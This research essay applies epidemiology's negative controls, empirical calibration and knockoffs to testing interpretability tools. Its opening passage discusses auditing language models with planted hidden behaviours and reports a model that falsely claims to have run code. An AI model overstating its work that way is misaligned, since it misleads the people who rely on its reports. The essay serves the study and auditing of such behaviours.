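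This is good evidence that success on models with planted behaviours doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but the study changed both the task and the origin of the behaviour. AuditBench's investigators must discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues' predictors know the behaviour and must judge a possible cause. A tool might be useful for the first task and useless for the second, even on the same model. Running the same prediction task on models with planted behaviours would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the behaviour's origin.

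One reply is that interpretability tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older language models, whose training data predated the cases' publication. In every case, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tool may have helped the original investigators, but these four cases are weak evidence that the investigators needed it.

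Planting is still defensible for causes that researchers can't edit cleanly. For example, removing every sign of a test from a prompt may change much else. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is also a proxy, since anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model doesn't need a tool to predict the result. They consider failure on such a proxy a bad sign for harder cases.

Natural behaviours that someone has already found by other means also provide partly known answers. Kane and colleagues tried their fine-tuning method on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of each behaviour. For the false claims about code, this produced 64% of the effect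 of training all the weights, but it produced none of the effect for the other two behaviours.

The method therefore picked out the behaviour that the search had found. But insulting users and recommending drugs might be harder to teach to any model than overstating its work, because safety training probably discourages them more. A model of similar size that never claims to have run code would be a better control. Kane and colleagues did compare models in another test, on expressions of distress that Gemma produces in long conversations. Gemma took up the behaviour from a smaller share of the weights than two models not known for it. Kane and colleagues state that they have not established how often the method would miss a hidden behaviour or report one that isn't there.

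## How epidemiology uses negative controls

Epidemiologists have long needed ways to check a finding when nobody knows the right answer. In an observational study, researchers record who received a treatment and what happened afterwards, but they don't decide who receives it. If the treated people do better, the treatment may have helped them, or they may have been healthier to begin with. In the second case, health is a confounder, a cause of both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but they can't be sure they have measured them all. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning treatment at random, but they are often too small to detect rare effects. Negative controls help researchers check whether bias remains in an observational result after adjustment.

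### Protection before the flu season

Many studies that followed older people over time found that those vaccinated against influenza were half as likely to die in winter as those who weren't. This benefit was implausibly large, because a vaccine can't prevent more deaths than the disease causes, and influenza accounted for only about 5% of winter deaths, according to *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*.

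Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested for bias by examining months when the vaccine had almost nothing to prevent. They used the records of 72,527 people aged 65 and over, covering eight years. For each part of the year, they calculated the relative risk, the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. A value of 1 means the two groups had the same risk. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

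| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before influenza arrived, and the difference shrank once it arrived. If the vaccine were causing the difference, it should have grown instead. Jackson and colleagues conclude that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent benefit during influenza season.

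Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records made the problem worse by moving the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. This may be because people who often see a doctor have more recorded diagnoses and more chances to get vaccinated. Adjustment would then make the vaccinated group look sicker than it was. Without the pre-season months as a check, the researchers might have trusted the adjusted estimates more.

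The same figures are much less useful for estimating the vaccine's true effect. Suppose the observed relative risk is the true one multiplied by a bias factor. Before the season the true relative risk should be 1, so the bias factor is 0.39. If it stayed the same during the season, the true relative risk of death would be 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean the vaccine made people 44% more likely to die. Using the bias factor from after the season instead gives 0.56 / 0.74 = 0.76, a reduction of 24%. The bias evidently faded over the year, perhaps because many of the people who were too ill to get vaccinated died early. If it faded at a steady rate, the bias factor midway would be the square root of 0.39 × 0.74, or 0.54, and the true relative risk would be about 1.04. The same calculation for hospital admissions gives 0.99. These estimates fit the researchers' conclusion, but they depend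 entirely on how the bias changed between the two control periods.

The vaccine may still work even if the estimate of its effect is biased. NBC New York's *Flu Vaccine* quotes Jackson as saying, "We cannot exclude that there is an effect."

Later researchers tested their corrections on the months before flu season. MDedge, a medical news service, describes a 2008 study led by Michael L. Jackson in which vaccinated people at first appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia during those months. After the researchers adjusted for frailty and illness, the difference essentially disappeared. This makes their adjusted estimates for flu season more credible, though it doesn't prove them right.

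*Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations* covers about 68,000 pneumonia admissions among members of a Californian health plan. Vaccinated people again had a lower risk before the influenza season, but this time the association strengthened when influenza arrived. The researchers estimated that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of admissions for pneumonia and influenza among people aged 65 and over (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.5%). They found no significant effect on admissions for injuries, which the vaccine shouldn't prevent.

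### No causal link and a shared bias

Deaths before the flu season serve as a negative-control outcome, which is an outcome that the exposure (the treatment, habit or event under study) doesn't affect. A negative-control exposure is an exposure that doesn't affect the outcome under study. Researchers repeat the main analysis with the control in place of the real outcome or exposure. If the control meets its definition, any association they find must come from bias or chance.

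Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. They set two conditions for a valid control, which Bots and colleagues explain in their guidance of August 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*:

1. The control has no causal link to the variable it is tested against. The exposure must not affect a negative-control outcome, directly or indirectly, and a negative-control exposure must not affect the outcome.
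2. The control has a shared bias structure with the variable it replaces. If frailty distorts the relation between vaccination and winter deaths, it must also distort the relation between vaccination and the control outcome.

Deaths in plane crashes would meet the first condition for the influenza study but fail the second. The vaccine doesn't prevent plane crashes, but frail people are no more likely than others to die in one. An analysis of these deaths would therefore show no association with vaccination even if frailty had badly distorted the main result.

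Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers choosing a control first list the common causes of the exposure and the outcome, ideally in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers then look for candidates that meet the first condition. For a drug and a possible side effect, good signs are that the product label doesn't list the effect, large studies have not found it, and no convincing case reports or animal experiments point to it. Next, researchers check how many confounders each candidate shares with the variable of interest. Few candidates match perfectly, so researchers should decide beforehand whether a control must share every confounder or only the main ones, and how similar the confounders' effects must be.

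The second condition causes more trouble because researchers can't verify it from their data. In *Method Validity*, a chapter of a handbook on analysing health records, Schuemie considers the true structure of confounding unknowable. Even if researchers knew it, Schuemie doubts that they could find a control with exactly the same confounding and no causal effect. The handbook therefore recommends using many controls, in the hope that together they contain the relevant biases. Bots and colleagues still ask researchers to justify the match, but in a review they cite of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% gave a reason to expect a shared bias structure, and 43.5% didn't name the type of bias the controls were meant to detect.

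The two conditions can also conflict, because a control that closely resembles the real outcome is more likely to have a real causal link to the exposure. The months just before and after the flu season are a good control because the same people are at risk of the same outcomes. But *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, describes an objection that some influenza may circulate in those months, so the vaccine could prevent some deaths then. The review responds with a study that used the same database as an earlier one but a different statistical method, which imitates random assignment. With this method, the apparent benefit outside the season disappeared, whereas it should have remained if the vaccine had produced it by preventing influenza.

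### Implausible causes of multiple sclerosis

Schuemie gives an example of negative-control exposures from a study of childhood diseases and later multiple sclerosis. The researchers included three events that they didn't believe could cause the disease: a broken arm, concussion and tonsil removal. Two of the three were statistically significantly associated with it. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of two or more would be 0.7%, so bias is a much better explanation than luck. For instance, patients may search their memories for past injuries more thoroughly than healthy people do.

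Another possible explanation is that one of the "implausible" causes is real. *Concussion in adolescence and risk of multiple sclerosis* (2017) used Swedish hospital records, which don't depend on patients' memories. It compared each of 7,292 patients with ten people who didn't have the disease. The odds of multiple sclerosis were 1.22 times as high after one recorded concussion between the ages of 11 and 20, and 2.33 times as high after more than one. The researchers suggest that a head injury may start an immune reaction against the nervous system.

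The Swedish study used broken limbs as a negative control and found no notable association with multiple sclerosis. This was a good choice because if people who later develop the disease simply had more accidents, or were more likely to go to hospital after one, they should also have had more recorded fractures. The study is still observational, and some other difference could affect concussions but not fractures. Even so, its results make concussion a poor negative control for multiple sclerosis, because researchers who used it that way could mistake a real effect for bias.

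### Naming the controls in advance

Researchers who choose their controls after seeing the results can make almost any finding look sound. In *Prespecified Falsification End Points*, Prasad and Jena (2013) therefore ask researchers to name several implausible claims, or "falsification hypotheses", beforehand and test them with methods similar to those of the main analysis. They focus mainly on rare harms, which trials often miss. In one of their examples, pooled trials of a type of bone drug recorded only 12 cases of an unusual thigh fracture, while a later observational study recorded 716.

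Their main example is the link between pneumonia and proton pump inhibitors, drugs that reduce stomach acid. Less acid might let more bacteria grow in the stomach, so the drugs could plausibly cause pneumonia. But people who take them may also be less healthy in ways the records don't show, and doctors who readily prescribe the drugs may also readily diagnose pneumonia. An earlier study by Jena and others found that users also had more chest pain, urinary tract infections, osteoarthritis, rheumatoid arthritis flare-ups, and deep vein blood clots. The drugs are unlikely to cause all of these.

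Choosing negative-control outcomes after seeing the results can make a biased analysis look sound. Suppose an analysis is so biased that each implausible outcome has an 80% chance of showing a false association, independently of the others. If researchers name three outcomes in advance, there is a 0.8% chance that none of them will show an association. If they test 20 outcomes, there is a 79% chance that at least three will show no association, and they could report only three of those. A stricter significance level wouldn't solve this, because readers still wouldn't know about the other 17. Prasad and Jena suggest using three or four outcomes, either named in advance or chosen because they are very common, and recording these choices in a public registry.

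They also recommend positive controls, which they call verification analyses. A study that reports a new side effect of the blood thinner clopidogrel, such as seizures, should also detect the bleeding the drug is known to cause. If it doesn't, the way the researchers selected patients may have hidden real effects.

Prasad and Jena go too far when they write that the other associations make a raised risk of pneumonia unlikely. Those associations show that the comparison between users and non-users is biased, but the drugs could still cause some cases of pneumonia. Ramsay, Pratt and colleagues (2013), in *Proton pump inhibitors and the risk of pneumonia*, compared 6,775 patients with themselves at different times, which removes the effect of any trait that stays constant. Admissions for pneumonia still rose after patients started the drugs. This method can't remove the effect of causes that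 change over time, such as a new illness that leads to both the prescription and the pneumonia. Maret-Ouda, Panula and colleagues (2023), in *Proton pump inhibitor use and risk of pneumonia*, still described the existing evidence as inconclusive. Prasad and Jena's closing caution is more accurate, because it allows that a real effect can exist alongside false associations.

### What a null result leaves open

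Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue in *Negative controls* that a negative control may lack specificity, showing an association even if the main result has no confounding. This can happen when faulty measurement or missing data affects only the control. A control may also lack sensitivity, showing no association even if confounding has distorted the main result.

A negative control can give false reassurance when biases in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that treated people are in poorer health but also smoke less. Poor health multiplies their risk of the control outcome by 1.25 and less smoking multiplies it by 0.8, so the two effects cancel. For the main outcome, the factors might be 1.6 and 0.95, which together raise the risk by 52%. The control misses this bias, even though it shares both confounders with the main outcome, because their relative strengths differ. For the same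 reason, a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main result. Even a very large study that rules out all but a tiny association between the treatment and the control outcome may therefore reveal little about the size of the main bias.

Most studies also can't rule out a moderate association. For example, a control outcome might have a relative risk of 1.05 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.58. The result isn't statistically significant, but it is compatible with a bias that raises the risk by half. A researcher who treats every non-significant result as null would report that the control showed no bias, while one who requires the whole interval to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 would call the result inconclusive. Bots and colleagues want researchers to state their definition of a null result before the analysis and to consider whether the study has enough data to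 produce one.

Some biases make real effects look smaller, and negative controls often fail to reveal them. Suppose a database records at random whether many of its patients took a drug. The "treated" and "untreated" groups will then each include people who took the drug and people who didn't, and a drug that doubles a risk may appear to raise it by only 30%. A control outcome that the drug doesn't affect will still show no association, however bad the records are. Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls may work better here. The same is true of interpretability tools. A tool that always returned a blank heatmap would never raise a false alarm on a clean model, so its failure would show only when it was tested on a model with a planted shortcut.

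Several controls can give conflicting results, and averaging them can hide the conflict. If the bias appears to raise a risk in one control and lower it in another, the average may suggest no bias. Bots and colleagues mention that researchers can rank the controls beforehand by how well they meet the conditions. They also advise researchers to state the expected direction of the bias and to treat negative controls as one part of the evidence.

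### Controls that nothing could fail

Schuemie warns against using the last digit of a person's social security number as a negative control. The digit is practically random, so it has no causal effect on disease, but it is also unrelated to age, income, health or anything else that could confound a study. At the usual 5% level, it would show no significant association about 95% of the time no matter how biased the study was, so passing this test is no evidence that a study is free of confounding.

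Some controls for interpretability tools seem to have the same weakness. The epidemiology works above don't discuss these tools, so the comparison is an inference from their argument. Instead of a confounder, the tester has to consider what might make a tool report a cue that the model doesn't use. The tool may highlight anything conspicuous, or a probe may memorise its training examples. A useful negative control is one where the suspected fault could produce a false alarm.

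Adebayo and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their heatmaps. This baseline is the closest counterpart to the last digit, because almost any coherent picture would do better than noise. The 16 null features in the earlier test of sparse autoencoders were similarly easy to reject.

Other controls are useful for one fault and useless for another.

| Control | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
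|---|---|---|
| A network with random weights, given images with the cue | The tool traces edges in the image. | The tool highlights whatever the network has learned to detect. |
| A clean model, given images without the cue | The tool highlights one corner whatever is in it. | The tool highlights conspicuous objects. |
| A clean model, given images with the cue | The tool highlights conspicuous objects. | The tool credits cues that a network encodes but doesn't use, if this network doesn't encode the cue. |
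| A probe trained on a random label for each word | The probe memorises words. | The probe relies on a word's position in the text. |
| A language model with a different planted behaviour | The investigator's guesses fit almost any chatbot. | The investigator reports hidden behaviours in models that have none. |

By this standard, the clean sound classifiers that Bolaños and colleagues tested were a weak control if their clips contained no laughter. The plausible but false claims that Karvonen and colleagues used were a much stronger control, because a tool that made any plausible cause look real would have failed on them.

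Testers can check a control's potential for bias by building a tool with the suspected fault and running it on the control. On untagged radiographs, for example, an edge detector has no hospital tag to highlight, so it would pass a test for false alarms about tags. On tagged radiographs, it would highlight the tag's border and fail, so this second control can reveal the fault. For tools that investigate language models, the faulty version could always report the same list of common complaints about chatbots. If it passes, the control can't distinguish investigation from guesswork.

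Testers also have an advantage with the first condition. Nobody can observe the same teenager both with and without a concussion, but a tester can add a tag to a radiograph and measure how the network's output changes. This matters most for the controls with the greatest potential for bias. The ideal clean model for testing whether a tool confuses encoding with use would encode the tag as strongly as the planted model does but not use it. Balancing the tag across the classes might produce such a model, but the network might still use the tag a little. Testers should therefore measure the change in output for every clean model and, as with a null result in epidemiology, decide beforehand how small it must be.

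## Calibrating interpretability scores with many controls

A single negative control can reveal that a method is biased, but it can't show how much bias to expect in the next result. With dozens of controls, researchers can measure how far off a method's estimates usually are when there is nothing to find, then compare a new estimate with those errors. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2013) introduced this approach, called empirical calibration, for studies of drug safety. Testers could use it to calibrate heatmap scores for suspected shortcuts.

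### Measuring the usual bias

An ordinary p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug has no effect and the study has no bias. Calibration drops the second assumption. Researchers repeat the study with drugs that don't cause the outcome. For each of these drugs, y_i is the logarithm of the estimated relative risk, s_i is its standard error, and b_i is the bias, which is the value y_i would reach with unlimited data. The model is

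b_i ~ N(μ, σ²) and y_i ~ N(b_i, s_i²),

where N(a, v) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance v. Researchers find the μ and σ that best fit the controls. If a new drug has a log estimate y and a standard error s, the one-sided p-value for a raised risk is

p = 1 − Φ((y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With μ and σ at zero, this is the ordinary p-value.

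More data reduce s but not σ, so even a very large sample doesn't remove a study's bias. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 22 outcomes that stress shouldn't affect had an average hazard ratio (the ratio of two groups' rates of an outcome) of only 1.02. Yet 10 were significant even at a strict threshold of 0.00625, and none was significant after calibration. Similarly, averaging a heatmap score over thousands of images makes it more precise but doesn't remove the tool's bias towards conspicuous objects.

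Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues repeated three published analyses in other databases, then ran each on drugs with no known link to the outcome. One analysis examined isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and two examined sertraline, an antidepressant. They calibrated each control with the distribution fitted to all the other controls.

| Analysis | Controls significant before calibration | Controls significant after | Estimate for the drug | Calibrated p-value |
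|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid and liver injury, cohort | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| Sertraline and stomach bleeding, case-control | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| Sertraline and stomach bleeding, patients compared with themselves | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 2.1 | 0.84 |

All three drug estimates had an ordinary p-value below 0.001. For isoniazid, the log estimate was 1.39 with a standard error of about 0.20, and the controls had a μ of −0.05 and a σ of 0.54. The estimate was therefore 1.44 / √(0.54² + 0.20²) = 2.5 standard deviations above the usual bias. In the case-control analysis of sertraline, μ was 0.90, so a typical harmless drug appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5, more than sertraline did. Sertraline may still cause bleeding, but these analyses can't distinguish its effect from their bias.

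*Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* found similar bias in three databases, where drugs that served as negative controls had average rate ratios from 1.18 to 1.31 instead of the correct value of 1. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues estimate that at least 54% of significant findings in the observational literature would no longer be significant after calibration. This estimate is much less certain than the results in the table because it assumes a typical bias for thousands of studies whose bias nobody measured.

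### Whether the controls resemble the suspect

Epidemiologists usually want a negative control to have the same bias structure as the relation under study. *Negative controls and how to use them* treats calibration as a separate framework because calibration does not require this of each control. Calibration instead assumes that the bias in the new result comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls.

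Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen challenged this assumption with a simulation in which calibration hid real effects because the controls had an average odds ratio of 3 while the relation under study had little bias. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that the simulation was unrealistic. They had never seen real controls with such large and uniform bias, and said a researcher who did would abandon the analysis. But they accepted that calibrating each control against the others shows only that the controls resemble one another, not that the suspected effect resembles them.

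The reply also describes an unadjusted comparison of two painkillers in which the controls varied so much that, after calibration, no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant, however many patients the study included. Calibration had revealed a problem with the analysis, which the researchers largely fixed by matching similar patients. Little bias then remained, and calibration hardly changed the p-values. Similarly, if a tool often gives 40% of its attribution to cues that a model ignores, testers should look for a better tool before they collect more images.

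### Synthetic positive controls

Researchers also need to know how an analysis behaves when there is a real effect. Natural positive controls are scarce, and the exact size of their effects is rarely known. Doctors also change their behaviour once they know a drug is harmful, which distorts the records. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) therefore makes positive controls out of negative ones.

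One of their negative controls was ingrowing nails, which neither dabigatran nor warfarin, both blood thinners, should cause. If n patients developed an ingrowing nail while taking dabigatran, adding n simulated cases doubles the risk. The researchers used this method to create relative risks of 1.5, 2 and 4.

They fitted a model that predicts each outcome from thousands of items in the medical records, then made patients with a higher predicted risk more likely to receive a simulated case. For ingrowing nails, one of the strongest predictors was an earlier fungal nail infection. If they had assigned the simulated cases at random, those cases would have had no confounding and the analysis would have looked too accurate.

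The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true relative risk, before and after calibration. SSRIs are the group of antidepressants that includes sertraline.

| Analysis | True risk 1, before | True risk 1, after | True risk 4, before | True risk 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran, no adjustment | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Dabigatran, matched patients | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
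| SSRIs, case-control | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| SSRIs, patients compared with themselves | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

For the real question about dabigatran and bleeding, calibration greatly widened the interval from the unadjusted analysis but barely changed the one from the matched analysis.

The simulated cases reproduce only the confounding that the records measure. If the records omit frailty, it can affect the real cases directly but the simulated ones only through recorded traits that accompany it. At a relative risk of 2, half of the cases among people taking the drug are simulated. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may therefore underestimate the bias. Researchers can avoid synthetic controls by using an option described in *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a guide to the OHDSI research network's software. This option assumes that bias doesn't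 change with the size of the true effect, which may also be wrong.

### Planting a shortcut with its natural companions

Synthetic positive controls and planted shortcuts both add an effect to a case that has none, but they differ at nearly every later step.

| Step | Synthetic positive control | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An outcome that the drug doesn't cause | Training data without the cue |
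| What researchers add | Simulated cases among people who take the drug | A cue on examples of one class |
| What sets the size of the effect | The number of added cases | How much the model comes to rely on the cue during training |
| How researchers confirm the effect | By arithmetic | By changing the cue and measuring the output |
| Which examples receive the addition | Mostly patients who were already at risk | Often every example in the class, or a random share |

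Most planted shortcuts lack the accompanying cues shown in the last row. A natural hospital tag comes with that hospital's scanner, image brightness and patients. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag onto every pre-puberty radiograph, so it was correlated with age group but not with other signs of a hospital. It may therefore have been easier to find than a natural tag. A network trained on real hospital data might rely on both the tag and brightness, so a correct heatmap would assign less importance to the tag.

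Testers could preserve some of these correlations by copying the epidemiologists' method. They would fit a model that predicts whether an image has a natural tag from the image's other properties, then paste tags at the predicted rates. If the model gave dark images a 60% chance of a tag and bright images 20%, the testers would tag 60% of the dark images in the target class and 20% of the bright ones. The planted tag would then keep the natural tag's link with darkness, but it would lack any link that the testers hadn't measured.

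A more realistic plant also makes the right answer less certain, because the network may learn to use darkness instead of the tag. The spurious score can still measure reliance on the tag, since testers change only the tag when they calculate it. Testers should use both kinds of plant and match them on reliance. If a tool finds the isolated tag much more often than the correlated one, its detection rate on isolated tags probably overstates how often it would find real shortcuts.

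### Forty cues that a model ignores

Here is an invented example of calibration for a heatmap. An auditor suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag, which receives 0.18 of the attribution on an average tagged image. The auditor chooses 40 other cues that are as conspicuous as the tag, such as wires, other markers and written notes, and confirms that adding or removing each one hardly changes the output. These ignored cues receive a mean share of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The tag is therefore

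(0.18 − 0.10) / 0.04 = 2

standard deviations above them, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

Suppose the auditor had used heatmaps of random noise as the baseline, and these gave the tag's area a mean share of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The tag would be 16 standard deviations above the noise mean, but a typical ignored cue would be 8 above it, so nearly every conspicuous cue would look like a shortcut. The false-alarm measure that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2022 tests a clean network, but it doesn't show how much the credit varies across many ignored cues.

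The p-value of 0.02 depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Version of the example | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, with μ and σ known exactly | 0.02 |
| The tag's own share has a standard error of 0.03 | 0.05 |
| The ignored cues' shares follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution | 0.04 |
| The controls provide as much information as 13 independent ones | 0.04 |
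| The model actually uses 4 of the 40 cues, which each receive 0.30 | 0.20 |

The normality assumption is doubtful for attribution shares, because they can't fall below zero and a few ignored cues may receive a lot of credit. A log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a longer upper tail, which roughly doubles the p-value here. The error is larger for higher shares. For a cue at 0.22, the p-value is 0.001 with the normal distribution and 0.013 with the log-normal. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues found that more complex distributions didn't improve their results, but they were modelling the logarithms of relative risks, which have no lower limit.

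An auditor can avoid choosing a distribution by ranking the tag among the ignored cues, as in the test against random networks. With 40 controls, the p-value is 0.049 if exactly one control scores at least as high as the tag. If none does, the p-value is 0.024, which is the lowest possible value however high the tag's share is.

If the 40 cues are eight kinds of marker in five colours each, and scores for markers of the same kind have a correlation of 0.5, the cues give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The auditor then knows the usual bias less precisely, and allowing for this raises the p-value to about 0.04, compared with 0.03 for 40 independent cues. For this reason, Schuemie advises against near-duplicates such as fractures of the left and right thigh bone.

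Wang, Zhu and colleagues simulated 100 correlated controls in *An Augmented Method for Empirical p-value Calibration in Observational Studies* (2024). The original calibration still worked, but its rejection rate varied more between repetitions than that of their own method, which averages estimates from many subsamples. Their simulation gave each control its own random confounding and correlated only the remaining noise. It doesn't cover cues that all share the same bias, for instance because they are all bright and the suspected tag is dark, and adding more cues of the same kind wouldn't remove that bias.

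Invalid controls can do the most damage. In the last row of the table, four cues that the model really uses raise the mean to 0.12 and the standard deviation to 0.07, so the tag no longer stands out. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues expected a few wrong controls to matter little, which is reasonable if the effects of those controls are small compared with the spread of the bias. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a form of calibration for sets of controls that are only partly valid. Auditors can largely avoid the problem by editing each cue and excluding any whose edit changes the output.

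An auditor who can edit the tag cleanly can find out whether the network relies on it without a heatmap. Calibration is more useful for testing the tool itself, or for a suspected cue that is hard to edit, such as signs of a patient's sex spread across a chest radiograph. Small pasted markers would be poor controls for such a diffuse cue. The auditor would need other diffuse properties that the network encodes but ignores, and those are much harder to confirm.

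For drug studies, Schuemie recommends 50 to 100 controls as a rule of thumb, while the 2018 paper suggests that 30 may be enough. With 40 independent controls and an observed standard deviation of 0.04, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.033 and 0.051. With 10 controls, the range would be 0.028 to 0.073.

### Knockoff features

In 2015, Barber and Candès introduced a related method that makes a negative control for every feature. Each control, called a knockoff, is an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but no link to the label beyond what the real features explain. Formally, swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.

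Researchers then fit a model to the features and the knockoffs together and calculate

W_j = importance of feature j − importance of its knockoff.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction of the label, the model has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. At a threshold t, the estimated share of false findings is

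(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t).

Researchers use the lowest threshold at which this share is at most q, and report the features with W_j at or above it. This keeps the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported features that are false, at or below q. Suppose q is 10%. If 20 features are above t and one is below −t, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%, and they can report all 20. If only 12 are above t, the estimate is 17% and they need a higher threshold.

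The method can't report fewer than ten features when q is 10%, because the numerator is always at least 1. It suits a search through hundreds of candidate features, but it would never report a single planted tag on its own.

The original knockoff method was for linear models. In 2018, Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv extended it to any relation between the features and the label, as long as researchers know the distribution of the features. That year, Lu, Fan, Lv and Noble applied it to neural networks in DeepPINK. Their network has an extra first layer in which each feature competes with its knockoff, and the trained weights determine the importance of both.

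The guarantee is about whether a feature adds information about the label, which can differ from whether an existing network uses that feature. If a tag on a radiograph only repeats what the bones already show about the label, reporting the tag counts as a false discovery, even though a network might rely on it. DeepPINK also trains a new network on the features and knockoffs, so it doesn't test one already in use.

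An auditor could adapt the method by replacing the label with the existing network's output. A feature that the network ignores then adds nothing to the prediction of that output, so the guarantee would apply to the network's reliance on features. The auditor would still need accurate knockoffs, which are hard to make for images. Neighbouring pixels nearly determine one another, so a pixel's knockoff has to be almost indistinguishable from the original. Knockoffs are more promising for a table of named properties, such as brightness, beam direction and the presence of a tag.

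### Checks before the result

Calibration helps little if researchers choose the controls or the cut-off after seeing the result. In *Objective study validity diagnostics*, Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025) propose setting thresholds for several checks in advance and revealing a study's result only if it passes. They tried this on 11,716 comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, using outcomes that the drugs shouldn't affect. The bias in the table is the average absolute error on the log scale.

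| Check required | Analyses that passed | Bias in those analyses | Intervals that wrongly excluded "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.38 | 15.2% |
| Low bias on a stricter set of negative controls | 82.9% | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| The two groups have similar medical histories | 42.0% | 0.28 | 11.0% |
| Over half of the patients could plausibly have received either drug | 23.8% | 0.02 | 4.7% |
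| All five checks | 13.9% | 0.00 | 3.9% |

The negative-control check removed little bias on its own, at least at a threshold that most analyses passed. Checking that the patients were comparable helped far more. This suggests that heatmap testers should check that the control cues match the suspected cue in size, contrast and position, and not rely only on a summary of the controls' scores. The combined checks left 86% of the questions unanswered. Every true effect was null, so the experiment also can't show how many real effects the checks would have hidden.

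Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, recommend running the whole analysis on a negative control, including the rule for choosing which result to report. In their standard example, one analysis has a 2% chance of producing a convincing result when there is nothing to find. If researchers try 20 independent analyses and report the best, that chance rises to 33%. An auditor who tries 20 combinations of layer and baseline until the tag stands out has the same problem.

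These methods can be combined into one protocol for testing an interpretability tool:

1. Choose the tool, its settings and the score. Build planted models with several strengths of reliance, as well as clean models, and measure how much each relies on the cue.
2. Choose at least 30 varied control cues, and preferably 50 or more, that match the planted cue. Edit each one to confirm that the model ignores it.
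3. Register the thresholds and the pass rule. For example, the tool might have to flag at most 5% of the clean models and at least 80% of the planted ones, with enough models to make both rates informative.
4. Give the models and cues code names, so that the analyst doesn't know which are planted.
5. Run every model and control cue through the whole analysis, including any search for the best layer or the most striking image.
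6. Calibrate each control cue against the others. Reveal the code names only if about the expected share is significant, and report the test even if it fails.

The analyst may change the procedure after a failed check, as Schuemie allows in drug studies, but only before seeing the results of interest. The analyst then has to rerun all the controls with the new procedure.

Published interpretability studies already follow several of these steps. Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance in both planted and clean networks. Rahman and colleagues fixed each pass rule before testing it, as did Kane and colleagues. Casper and colleagues kept four triggers secret from the teams in their competition, and Anthropic's blind audit included benign models. Bolaños and colleagues ran clean audio classifiers through their whole procedure. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the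 full analysis on every randomised network.

None of these studies calibrates a tool's score against dozens of matched cues that the same model ignores. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* comes closest, with three matched controls for each sparse autoencoder feature. Auditors could often add this calibration without training another model, because many image collections already contain wires, markers and notes that could serve as the ignored cues.
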